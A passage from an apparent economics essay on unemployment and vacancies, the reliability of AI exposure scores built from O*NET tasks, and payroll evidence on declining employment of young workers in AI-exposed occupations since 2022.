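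Pascual Restrepo, then finishing a doctorate at MIT, thought skill mismatch mattered more. Marginal Revolution's *Skill mismatch unemployment is real and significant* (2015) summarizes his model, in which employers who cannot find people with the skills for new kinds of jobs create fewer of those jobs. Mismatch then lowers vacancies as well as hires per vacancy, and a recession makes the problem worse. When Şahin and colleagues let employers adjust their vacancies, the contribution of mismatch rose by at most half a point under assumptions they considered realistic.

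### Kocherlakota's change of view

Kocherlakota changed his mind within about two years. In *Two Kinds of Monetary Policymaking Errors* (Kocherlakota, 2016), he wrote that he had expected a rapid fall in unemployment to cause too much inflation, because workers needed time to move out of housing-related industries. But inflation began to weaken in 2011 and fell below the Fed's 2 percent target in early 2012. He also credited a 2012 talk by Lazear that summarized the research on mismatch, and he called his earlier concern "largely misplaced". In September 2012 he proposed keeping interest rates extraordinarily low at least until unemployment reached 5.5 percent, provided inflation stayed within a quarter of a point of the target.

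Even that threshold was cautious, since unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in 2019 with inflation still below 2 percent. If mismatch had caused 3 points of unemployment that monetary policy could not reduce, employers should have been bidding up wages long before then.

Kocherlakota's mistake probably did little damage, because he was only one member of the committee. In November 2010 he thought good policy would bring unemployment to 7.5 percent in three years, while the typical member thought it would reach about 7 percent. In 2016 he argued that the whole committee had been too cautious, since most members expected high unemployment and low inflation but did not do more.

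### The dispute of 2022

By early 2022, employers had more vacancies than there were unemployed people to fill them, and inflation was rising toward 7 percent. According to the Dallas Fed, the vacancy rate had never exceeded 5 percent between 2000 and 2019, but it reached 7.2 percent in 2022. The Fed wanted to reduce vacancies by raising interest rates, and economists disagreed about how much this would raise unemployment.

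Blanchard, Domash and Summers argued in a policy brief that the cost would be high. They rearranged the matching function to give unemployment directly:

*u* = *h* / [μ (*v*/*u*)*ᵃ*]

They held hires constant along the curve and estimated that matching efficiency had fallen by 20 percent during the pandemic. They also relied on the historical record, in which unemployment had climbed whenever vacancies dropped sharply. Money and Banking's *Can vacancies plunge without a significant rise of unemployment*, a commentary from the same summer, reached the same conclusion from data going back to 1950.

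Andrew Figura, a Fed economist, and Christopher Waller replied at the end of July. Figura and Waller (2022), in *What does the Beveridge curve tell us about the likelihood of a soft landing?*, put the matching function into the steady-state formula, so that layoffs entered the calculation explicitly:

*u* = *s* / [*s* + μ (*v*/*u*)*ᵃ*]

With *a* = 0.3, μ = 0.27 and a separation rate *s* of 1.1 percent, lowering the vacancy rate from 7 percent to its pre-pandemic level of 4.6 percent raises unemployment by only about 0.6 percentage points. Lowering it by the same amount again, to 2.2 percent, raises unemployment by 1.3 points. The curve is steep when vacancies are plentiful because many employers are competing for the same few workers. If one employer withdraws a vacancy, the worker who would have filled it soon finds another job.

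The two equations give similar results, so the main disagreement was about layoffs. In a steady state, hires equal *s*(1 − *u*), which barely changes as unemployment moves from 4 to 5 percent, so holding hires constant is almost the same as holding the separation rate constant. If *a* is 0.4 and the vacancy rate falls from 7 to 4.6 percent, the Blanchard formula gives a rise in unemployment from 3.6 to about 4.8 percent. Figura and Waller's formula gives a rise of 0.8 to 1.2 points for the same value of *a*, depending on matching efficiency.

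In their model, the same fall in vacancies would raise unemployment by 1.1 points instead of 0.6 if separations also rose by 10 percent, and by 3.2 points if they rose by 50 percent. Separations rose by about 20 percent from 2000 to 2002 and by 50 percent from 2007 to 2009. In those recessions the economy moved along the curve while rising layoffs pushed the curve outward. Fitting a single line to the historical data would therefore give a flatter curve and attribute to falling vacancies some of the unemployment that layoffs caused. Figura and Waller thought layoffs would stay low this time because 4.6 percent was still a high vacancy rate. They conceded that a large fall in vacancies without a recession would be unprecedented.

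Vacancies fell without a large rise in unemployment. Figura and Waller (2024), in *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us about the Likelihood of Soft Landings?*, reported that by August 2023 the vacancy rate had dropped by a little over 20 percent and unemployment had risen by 0.2 points. With a re-estimated *a* of 0.38, their model predicted a rise of 0.6 points. By July 2024, according to Payden & Rygel's *US job openings and unemployment* (2024), the vacancy rate had fallen from 7.4 to 4.9 percent and unemployment had risen by 0.5 points.

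Figura and Waller were right, but they showed only what would follow if layoffs stayed low. Their model did not predict layoffs, the most important part of the outcome. Layoffs then fell slightly, which they had not expected and could explain only tentatively. Their view of the Beveridge curve gets stronger support from evidence that vacancies also fell with little change in unemployment in regional US labor markets and in other advanced economies that had similar surges in vacancies.

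Vacancies began their long decline in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so it is harder to date any effect of AI on hiring.

### Rising skill requirements after 2008

Job advertisements provide more detailed evidence than a count of vacancies because they list what the employer wants. After 2008, US employers increasingly asked for degrees and experience in jobs that had not required them before. If employers were taking advantage of a large pool of applicants, the requirements should have come down as unemployment fell, but if they had reorganized the work around new technology, the change should have lasted.

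In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2016, final version 2018), Hershbein and Kahn compared online job advertisements from 2007 with those from 2010 to 2015. The share of advertisements stating education and experience requirements rose about 5 percentage points more in metropolitan areas that the recession had hit hard than in areas that had suffered less. The difference lasted through at least the end of 2015 and was largest in routine office work, the kind that software can most easily take over. Investment in equipment also tended to be higher in the areas and firms where requirements rose more.

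Wages in those routine office occupations also rose relative to wages in other occupations. This is hard to explain if employers were only being choosy, since an employer with plenty of applicants has no need to pay more. Hershbein and Kahn concluded that the recession had led employers to adopt new technology sooner, and that they could rule out cyclical explanations.

Alicia Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance studied the same kind of data and found a larger cyclical element. Employers asked for more education and experience when local unemployment was high, and relaxed some of these requirements as the labor market recovered. Together, the two teams' results suggest that about a third of the increase was cyclical and as much as two-thirds lasted at least until 2015.

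The lasting part of the rise in requirements is some of the best evidence that a recession can speed up technological change. But an employer may ask for a degree and then hire someone without one, and a requirement that a firm adopted opportunistically may survive from habit. Hershbein and Kahn's comparison of cities shows that the recession raised requirements, but not that technology was the reason. To link the rise to technology, they relied on evidence about investment, occupations and wages. Their paper appeared more than seven years after the recession ended.

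Either a temporary rise in hiring standards or a lasting change in the work could also have helped shift the Beveridge curve, and in 2010 the two would have looked the same. In either case, employers who insist on a degree fill each vacancy more slowly, so unemployment is higher at the same vacancy rate.

### When a shift in the curve means structural change

The Beveridge curve has shifted outward in most US recoveries since 1950, according to a 2014 finding by Peter Diamond and Ayşegül Şahin cited in the Roosevelt Institute's *The US Economy Is Still on the Path to a Soft Landing*. One reason is that employers post vacancies before they hire, so vacancies rise first in a recovery and unemployment falls later. On a graph, the two trace a counterclockwise loop. Someone who looked at the data midway through the loop, as Kocherlakota did in 2010, could easily mistake it for a lasting shift.

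Employers also vary how hard they recruit. They may advertise a job but offer low pay, set high standards or take their time over applications. Lazear and Spletzer cite research by Regis Barnichon and colleagues, who found that employers made 38 percent fewer hires per vacancy after the recession than earlier data would have predicted. That shortfall was more than enough to explain the whole shift in the curve. Posting a job online costs almost nothing, so employers may also advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

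Unemployment benefits can have a similar effect. During the recession Congress extended them to as many as 99 weeks, and some people may have waited longer before accepting a job. The economist Casey Mulligan attributed most of the fall in hours worked to benefits and other aid that made work less rewarding. Jesse Rothstein replied that a shortage of willing workers should have pushed wages up, but wages had fallen. Longer benefits may still have contributed to the shift, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause of high unemployment.

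In the pandemic, job-switching probably mattered more. Employers fill many vacancies with people who already have a job, and the standard model leaves these people out. If more workers want to switch, employers post more vacancies to attract them, and the vacancy rate rises with little effect on unemployment. Figura and Waller cite two studies that explain part of the 2022 peak this way. Those vacancies could then disappear without raising unemployment much.

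The 2008 recession had a lasting effect on the Beveridge curve. Figura and Waller estimate that matching efficiency dropped around that time and had not recovered by 2019. Kocherlakota was therefore right that the old relationship between vacancies and unemployment had broken down. But this did not mean that unemployment was structurally high, because employers also posted more vacancies than before. Cheap online job advertising could have caused the same drop in measured efficiency without any worker losing a job to technology.

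Structural change is a more convincing explanation when tightness also remains very uneven across occupations after the recovery, and when pay rises in the occupations that are short of workers. US data in 2012 did not fit this pattern, because mismatch between occupations was by then below its pre-recession level, according to Lazear and Spletzer. Europe in the 1980s did not fit it either. Country studies collected by Fiorella Padoa-Schioppa in 1991 found that mismatch did not explain much of the persistent unemployment there, although many economists had suspected that oil shocks and the decline of manufacturing had left workers with the wrong skills.

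Lazear and Spletzer cautioned in 2012 that no one could be sure whether the curve had shifted permanently until unemployment returned to its pre-recession level. It did not do so until 2017, almost seven years after Kocherlakota's speech. But the comparison of vacancies and jobseekers by industry had already cast serious doubt on his diagnosis by the end of 2011.

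## Occupational task data: automation forecasts since 2013 and AI exposure scores

Unemployment and vacancy data can reveal displacement only after it has begun. Since 2013, economists have also tried to predict which jobs are at risk by listing each occupation's tasks and judging which ones a machine could take over.

### How O*NET turns an occupation into tasks

Most of this research relies on O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed?*), or about 20 tasks per occupation. An acute care nurse, for example, sets up and monitors equipment such as ventilators and catheters.

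QualityInfo's *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills* explains that occupation analysts supplied the first entries, which O*NET has since updated with surveys of workers and occupational experts. Respondents report whether each task is part of the job, how important it is and how often they do it. O*NET classifies a task as "core" if most respondents do it and consider it important, and as "supplemental" otherwise.

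O*NET updates these ratings slowly. Each of its five main yearly releases from 2021 to 2025 updated the task ratings of between 78 and 100 occupations, according to its *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. At that pace, updating every occupation takes about 11 years. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) puts the cycle at five years, but the release notes do not support that figure. If AI changed what paralegals do in 2024, their task ratings might not reflect it until the 2030s.

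### From 47 percent to 9 percent

In September 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerization, over "perhaps a decade or two". They worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from nine O*NET ratings of job requirements they thought would be hardest to computerize, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and Frey and Osborne counted all jobs in occupations above 70 percent as high risk.

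Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in a 2016 paper for the OECD that people with the same job title often do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only 24 percent of these clerks could do their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. The three economists estimated how the tasks workers reported in a survey related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then used the result to calculate a probability for each worker. With the same 70 percent threshold, only 9 percent of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries.

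The lower figure makes better use of information about what workers do, but part of the drop is probably statistical. When tasks predict automation only loosely, the predicted probabilities cluster around the average and few exceed a high threshold. Both estimates also depend on the same 70 expert labels, so comparing them does not show whether the experts were right about what computers would be able to do.

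### How the forecasts turned out

Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends between 2023 and 2033, so that period is not quite over. They estimated what work it would become technically possible to automate, not how many people would lose their jobs. Many readers took their 47 percent figure as a forecast of mass unemployment, which has been inaccurate so far. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026.

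A fairer test is whether high-risk jobs did worse than others. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD ran this test in 2021 for 21 countries, using a later risk measure built on the same expert labels. From 2012 to 2019, employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk occupations and by 18 percent in low-risk ones. Total employment grew in every country, and grew faster in those that started with more high-risk jobs. The ranking therefore had some predictive value, even though the job losses readers expected did not follow. But routine work had been declining for decades, so a forecaster could have produced a similar ranking by extending old trends.

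In a 2022 article for BLS's *Monthly Labor Review*, Michael Handel examined whether job losses had accelerated beyond earlier trends in US occupations that writers on automation had often named as at risk. He found little sign of a general acceleration or a structural break from those trends. His data end before ChatGPT's release, so they are evidence about the forecasts of the 2010s, not the effects of generative AI.

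Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known forecast for a single occupation. He told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now," because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The New York Times reported that by May 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

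His defense is stronger for the task of reading scans than for the job of radiologist. AI has become much better at the task, so a forecast about it could well have been right but early. But a forecast that hospitals would need fewer radiologists was wrong about the direction of demand for at least nine years. Whatever happens to radiologists in the 2030s, someone who took his advice in 2016 would have missed a career in a field short of staff.

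Before a forecast's deadline, a predicted decline that is late looks the same as one that will never come, but later technology can show that the forecaster expected the wrong kind of work to be automated. Frey and Osborne gave dishwashers a 77 percent probability of automation and mathematicians about 5 percent. In the most widely used AI score, from 2023, dishwashers score 0 and mathematicians 1, the lowest and highest possible values, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, found the same reversal across the economy. Physical work with tools was the most exposed kind of activity in Frey and Osborne's forecast, while planning and design is the most exposed in scores for language models. Gao and Huang caution that part of the reversal comes from what each era counted as automation. Frey and Osborne estimated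 the chance that a machine could do a whole job, while the newer score measures how much of the job AI could speed up.

Forecasts of job losses from causes other than automation have a similar record. *Labor market impacts*, a paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes an attempt to measure offshoring risk that identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

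### How an AI exposure score is made

An AI exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or is observed doing. The 2023 score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a team at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They asked whether a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering quality. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model each sorted the tasks into three classes:

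| Class | Meaning | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model would not halve the time, or would lower quality | 0 |
| E1 | The model alone could halve the time | 1 |
| E2 | The model could halve the time with additional software built around it | 0.5 |

An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task ratings, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones.

| Task | Type | Rating | Share of working time (percent) | Use seen on Claude |
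|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices into the accounts | Core | 0.5 | 40 | None |
| Match invoices with purchase orders | Core | 0.5 | 20 | Automated |
| Write to suppliers about missing details | Core | 1 | 15 | AI assists the clerk |
| Settle disputes in person | Core | 0 | 15 | None |
| Draft a monthly spending summary | Supplemental | 1 | 5 | Too rare to count |
| File paper documents | Supplemental | 0 | 5 | None |

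The clerk's score is

[2 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) + 1 × (1 + 0)] / 10 = 0.5

The score falls to 0.3 if tasks that need extra software are given no weight, and rises to 0.7 if they are given full weight. The half weight is a convention meant to allow for the investment that such software requires.

In 2019 the economist Michael Webb published a score based on the text of patents rather than on people's judgments of what AI can do. He extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of AI patents and from O*NET's task descriptions. A task scores highly if similar pairs are common in the patents, and an occupation's score is a weighted average of its tasks' scores. Patents are dated, so economists can track the technology over time. But firms patent inventions that never work well or never sell, and they leave many useful ones unpatented.

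Anthropic combines the 2023 ratings with records of how people use Claude. A task counts only if its 2023 rating is at least 0.5 and it appears often enough in work-related use. It gets full weight if AI does it automatically, half weight if AI assists a person, and a weight in between if use is mixed. Anthropic then averages these weights across tasks in proportion to the working time each task takes. Mouchel and colleagues note that Claude estimates those time shares. The invoice clerk would score 0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.275.

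This score is much lower than 0.5, as scores based on observed use usually are. Anthropic estimates that LLMs could in theory help with 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but that Claude covers only 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 percent, and 30 percent of US workers have no coverage. But the clerk's firm might enter its invoices with a specialist AI product whose use Anthropic can't observe. The largest part of the clerk's job would then be automated but still count as zero.

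### How far the scores disagree

The number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the weight given to tasks that need extra software. In 2026, Mouchel and colleagues had seven open-weight AI models re-rate every O*NET task, giving them news and research about current AI and information about the workplace. They then counted the US workers in occupations with scores above 0.5. One version averaged the seven models' ratings equally, and another weighted the models to fit observed use of Claude.

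| Weight on tasks that need extra software or image recognition | GPT-4's 2023 ratings (millions of workers) | 2026 ratings (millions) | 2026 ratings fitted to Claude use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With GPT-4's ratings, the number of exposed workers rises more than thirteenfold from the top of the table to the bottom. The 2026 ratings produce a higher count than the 2023 ratings at low weights and a lower count at high weights, so whether measured exposure has risen or fallen depends on the weight chosen. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle that choice, because it depends on how much unrealized potential the user of the index wants to count.

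Some occupations' scores also changed a lot. At the usual half weight and with the fit to Claude use, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share counted as exposed dropped from 4.7 to 0.5 percent, so a retraining program that relied on the new score would reach almost none of these workers.

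Exposure scores also depend on which model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the 2023 instructions and the same tasks to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57 percent. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the averages ranged from 14 to 51 percent of tasks, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3 to 51 percent. For example, Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, but Gemini ranked them much lower.

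The choice of ratings can also change an economist's conclusions. When Yin and colleagues used the different ratings to estimate AI's effect on employment by county, one set gave a statistically significant fall and another a statistically insignificant rise. Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes this as a reversal from predicted losses to predicted gains. Since the rise was indistinguishable from zero, it is safer to conclude that the evidence for losses disappeared under the second set of ratings.

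Observed use does not solve the problem, because people who use a particular AI product are not typical workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of US employment but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business use. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of conversations. When Yin and Ogut kept the same task ratings and employment data but replaced Claude's consumer conversations with its business traffic, the estimated employment effect changed sign. When they adjusted the usage data to match the occupations of the whole workforce, the estimate based on Claude shrank by 93 percent and the one based on Microsoft's Copilot by 42 percent.

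These results also weaken one of Anthropic's arguments for its measure. BLS projects 0.6 points less employment growth by 2034 for every 10 points of coverage, and Anthropic regards this as some validation. Yin and Ogut found that the same adjustment to the workforce reduced a similar link by 45 percent. The BLS projections are also only forecasts, and Anthropic says that past ones have added little to a simple extension of existing trends.

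Exposure scores that disagree can still lead to the same result. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Washington research group EIG, used five exposure measures and consistently found little sign of an effect on employment. This is less reassuring than agreement on a large effect would be, because errors in a score often make a real effect look smaller, so several poor measures could all miss it. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* reports that studies in the wider literature have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, and attributes some of the variation to how the scores are calculated.

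### Why the 2023 ratings are out of date

Eloundou and colleagues told their raters to assume a model that worked with text, could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. Mouchel and colleagues told theirs to assume a system that plans, browses the web and uses ordinary office software with the worker's permission. Much of what needed extra software in 2023 is part of a standard product in late 2026. GPT-4 put 13.5 percent of tasks in E1, the class that a model could speed up alone, and six of the seven newer raters put a larger share there. In the invented example, moving data entry from E2, the class that needs extra software, to E1 would raise the clerk's score from 0.5 to 0.6.

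Economists still use the old scores in 2026. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) traced how the scores spread through policy research, often without the original paper's warnings. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues against publishing exposure as a fixed dataset.

Asking a newer model the old questions is not enough to update exposure scores. If a newer model rates a job as more exposed than GPT-4 did, the difference could reflect better AI or a rater that tends to score AI's abilities higher. The three newer models in the study by Yin and colleagues gave different ratings, so better AI can't be the whole explanation. Lund and colleagues add that ratings differ most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical tasks, where a list of tasks leaves out the most about how people work. Mouchel and colleagues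 used fairly small models to rate what larger ones can do, which may have made the ratings too cautious.

### What a score cannot show

AI may go unused for years on a task it could speed up. The 2023 ratings class "authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Legal limits, missing software connections and the need for a person to check the result can all delay firms' use of AI. Even among the tasks they class as feasible, the 2023 ratings are poor predictors of which ones people use Claude for. Mouchel and colleagues compared pairs of such tasks, one with enough observed use to count and one without. The task in use had the higher rating only 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half, when chance alone would give 50 percent. With their new ratings, the figure was 64 to 67 percent.

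A score also contains no information about demand for the product. The clerk's four exposed tasks take up 80 percent of working time. If AI halves the time each task takes, six clerks can process the invoices that used to require ten, but the firm will still need ten clerks if the number of invoices grows by two-thirds. Weintraub's staff faced the same difficulty in the 1930s.

AI that speeds up a task may help the worker instead of replacing them, and Eloundou and colleagues explicitly made no distinction between the two. Anthropic tries to distinguish them by giving automated use a heavier weight, but a firm can automate a task and keep the person who did it for the rest of the job. Economists disagree about how the tasks in a job combine to affect employment. Anthropic cites Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's argument that, in jobs where every step depends on the others, employment may fall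 only once AI has reached all the tasks. It also cites Menaka Hampole and colleagues, who argue that exposure concentrated in a few tasks harms labor demand less than the same average exposure spread evenly. Two occupations with a score of 0.5 could therefore have very different employment prospects.

Usage data can also miss displacement, because clerks whom a firm replaces with software stop appearing among the people who use AI at work. Yin and Ogut conclude that such data capture AI's help to active users better than its replacement of workers.

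### Exposure in job advertisements

Because O*NET changes slowly, a score based on it treats an occupation's tasks as fixed. Surveys that ask workers about their own tasks, as Arntz and colleagues' did, can show differences within an occupation. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) applies this approach to generative AI. Job advertisements can show how an occupation's tasks change from quarter to quarter.

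Wang and colleagues sampled 9.4 million US advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to extract the tasks from each one and then to judge whether generative AI could substantially shorten them. This gave every advertisement its own score. The average for all advertisements is Σ *wᵢeᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the share of advertisements for jobs of type *i* and *eᵢ* is their average exposure. Its change over time has three parts:

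change = Σ Δ*wᵢ* *eᵢ* + Σ *wᵢ* Δ*eᵢ* + Σ Δ*wᵢ* Δ*eᵢ*

The first part is reallocation, in which employers advertise fewer jobs of one type and more of another. The second is redesign, in which they list different tasks for the same type of job. The third is the interaction of the two.

Suppose half of all advertisements are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for drivers, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.4. Later, analysts make up 40 percent of advertisements and their exposure has fallen to 0.5, so the average is 0.32. Reallocation contributed −0.04, redesign −0.05 and the interaction +0.01. A fixed occupational score would have captured only the −0.04 from reallocation.

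In the real data, average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, reallocation accounted for 52 percent of the decline and redesign for 39.5 percent. Reallocation accounted for 71 percent among senior jobs, while the decline among junior jobs was split more evenly among the three parts.

The redesign figure suggests that occupational scores miss a good deal, but it does not show that AI caused the change. Average exposure was already changing before ChatGPT existed. Employers may reword an advertisement without changing the job, especially if they have started using AI to write advertisements. The method relies on a language model to judge exposure, so another model might give a different result. The reallocation could also be partly cyclical, since a slump in hiring for office jobs would reduce average exposure whatever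 caused the slump.

### Using exposure scores to monitor the labor market

Exposure scores help in deciding which occupations to monitor, and particularly which to rule out. Anthropic reports that 97 percent of the Claude use it observed fell into tasks that the 2023 ratings had classed as feasible. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because people cannot use a chatbot for physical tasks such as washing dishes. Even so, a statistical agency with a limited budget could reasonably collect more data on customer service representatives and programmers than on roofers.

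Scores are much weaker at predicting which of the remaining occupations will lose jobs. Lund and colleagues describe research by Morgan Frank and colleagues, who compared a decade of exposure scores with unemployment risk by occupation. The scores were only weakly related to one another, and no single one predicted the risk well. A combination of several did better, explaining about 30 percent of the variation in risk. Even an accurate score would not identify the cause of a decline, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* gives the example of how much employers over-hired during the pandemic.

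Having many scores to choose from also creates a risk of false alarms, because an economist who tries ten and reports only the one with the clearest result has in effect run ten statistical tests. Choosing the score before looking at the employment data reduces this risk, and publishing the results for several others would show how much the finding depends on the choice. A score built from AI use in 2025 has another problem, because the changes in employment may already have affected it.

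Anyone who updates a score should keep the old version. If new ratings moved a fast-growing occupation such as market research into the exposed group, the group's measured employment growth would rise even if no employer had changed its hiring. Comparing the same occupations under both versions would show that only the classification had changed.

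## Payroll records and the employment of young workers since 2022

Economists still have to check whether occupations with high exposure scores are losing jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a much-discussed paper, tries to do this using records from the payroll company ADP. The three Stanford economists first circulated it in August 2025. The results here are from their August 2026 revision, which has data through June 2026.

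### The ADP sample

ADP runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms each month from January 2021, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. To examine earlier trends, they used a smaller set of firms with records back to January 2018. They sorted occupations into quintiles by the 2023 exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues. They then compared employment by age and quintile with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

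The sample's main advantage is its size. In a typical month, the government's household survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and its estimates for such groups often jump by 20 percent or more from one month to the next.

The main disadvantages of the payroll records are missing job titles and an unusual mix of firms. About 30 percent of job titles are missing, so the economists filled in many of them from the same worker's other records. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile is down 12 percent since November 2022 with the filled-in titles and 8 percent without them. The sample has few firms with under ten employees and includes only firms that survived the whole period.

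### No economy-wide displacement

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

Studies that find no clear decline in employment are less reassuring than they sound, because AI has so far saved little working time. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, cite surveys in which American workers report that AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into a job cut, total employment would be only about 2 percent lower. Meng and Chen re-estimated two comparisons of occupations more and less exposed to AI that had found no clear decline. Neither was precise enough to rule out even this extreme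 case, though that conclusion depends on several assumptions they chose after seeing the results.

### How the 19 percent is calculated

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed quintiles fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three rose by about 10 percent. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, their employment would now be 110 percent of its starting level. It is 89 percent, so the shortfall is

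1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19 percent. The calculation needs no statistical model, but it does assume that employment in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

The result also depends on employment in less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the others. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, so total employment of young workers had fallen by only 2 percent. Suppose that without AI the numbers would have stayed at 57 and 43, and that four of the six people missing from exposed jobs took less exposed ones. The measured shortfall would be 19 percent, although AI had reduced exposed employment by only 11 percent. The gap counts workers who switch occupations twice, once as a loss in the exposed group and once as a gain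 in the comparison group.

Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations. This growth makes a general slump in those occupations a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out a hiring freeze, which would mostly affect people at the start of their careers.

### Hiring, separations and pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker first appears on a firm's payroll and a separation when one disappears from it. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages and levels of exposure to AI. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so rising layoffs cannot explain the employment gap between them. The gap opened because firms cut back on hiring young people for exposed jobs.

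A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this pattern without AI. About a quarter of the workers in a four-year age group grow out of it each year, so employers have to keep hiring just to hold its size constant. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on hiring at these ages. Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the St. Louis Fed, blame the business cycle and a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap exists in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where this difference in career timing matters less. This is a good reply, although their sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is small and volatile.

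Neither base pay nor the starting pay of newly hired young workers has changed much with exposure. This suggests that demand for young workers has weakened, whatever the cause, rather than that applicants have become scarce. However, the data exclude bonuses and stock, which are an important part of pay in many exposed occupations.

The best evidence that AI in particular contributed to the decline comes from how people use it. The economists used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to measure how much AI use in each occupation automates tasks and how much it assists people. Employment of young workers grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the automation measure was one standard deviation higher. This association weakened steadily with age. Assistance had no significant association with employment for young workers and a small positive one for workers over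 40. A slowdown caused by interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. But the records date from 2025 or later, when the decline was well under way, and Claude's users are not typical of the workforce. The high-automation group also includes receptionist and other office jobs that ordinary software had been replacing for years.

### Interest rates and technology firms

To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a regression across about 600 occupations:

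*gᵢ* = *a* + *b*₂*Q*₂ᵢ + *b*₃*Q*₃ᵢ + *b*₄*Q*₄ᵢ + *b*₅*Q*₅ᵢ + controls + error

Here *gᵢ* is the growth of young workers' employment in occupation *i* since November 2022, and each *Q* equals 1 if the occupation is in that exposure quintile and 0 if not. The coefficient *b*₅ is the difference in growth between the most and least exposed quintiles. If another characteristic of exposed occupations were responsible for the gap, adding it as a control should move *b*₅ toward zero.

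| Control | *b*₅, firms observed since 2018 (standard error) | *b*₅, firms observed since 2021 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 (0.036) | −0.193 (0.033) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 (0.041) | −0.174 (0.038) |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −0.152 (0.046) | −0.185 (0.047) |
| Whether the work can be done from home | −0.173 (0.040) | −0.171 (0.037) |
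| Share of workers with a college degree | −0.091 (0.053) | −0.059 (0.075) |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees | −0.080 (0.057) | −0.051 (0.075) |

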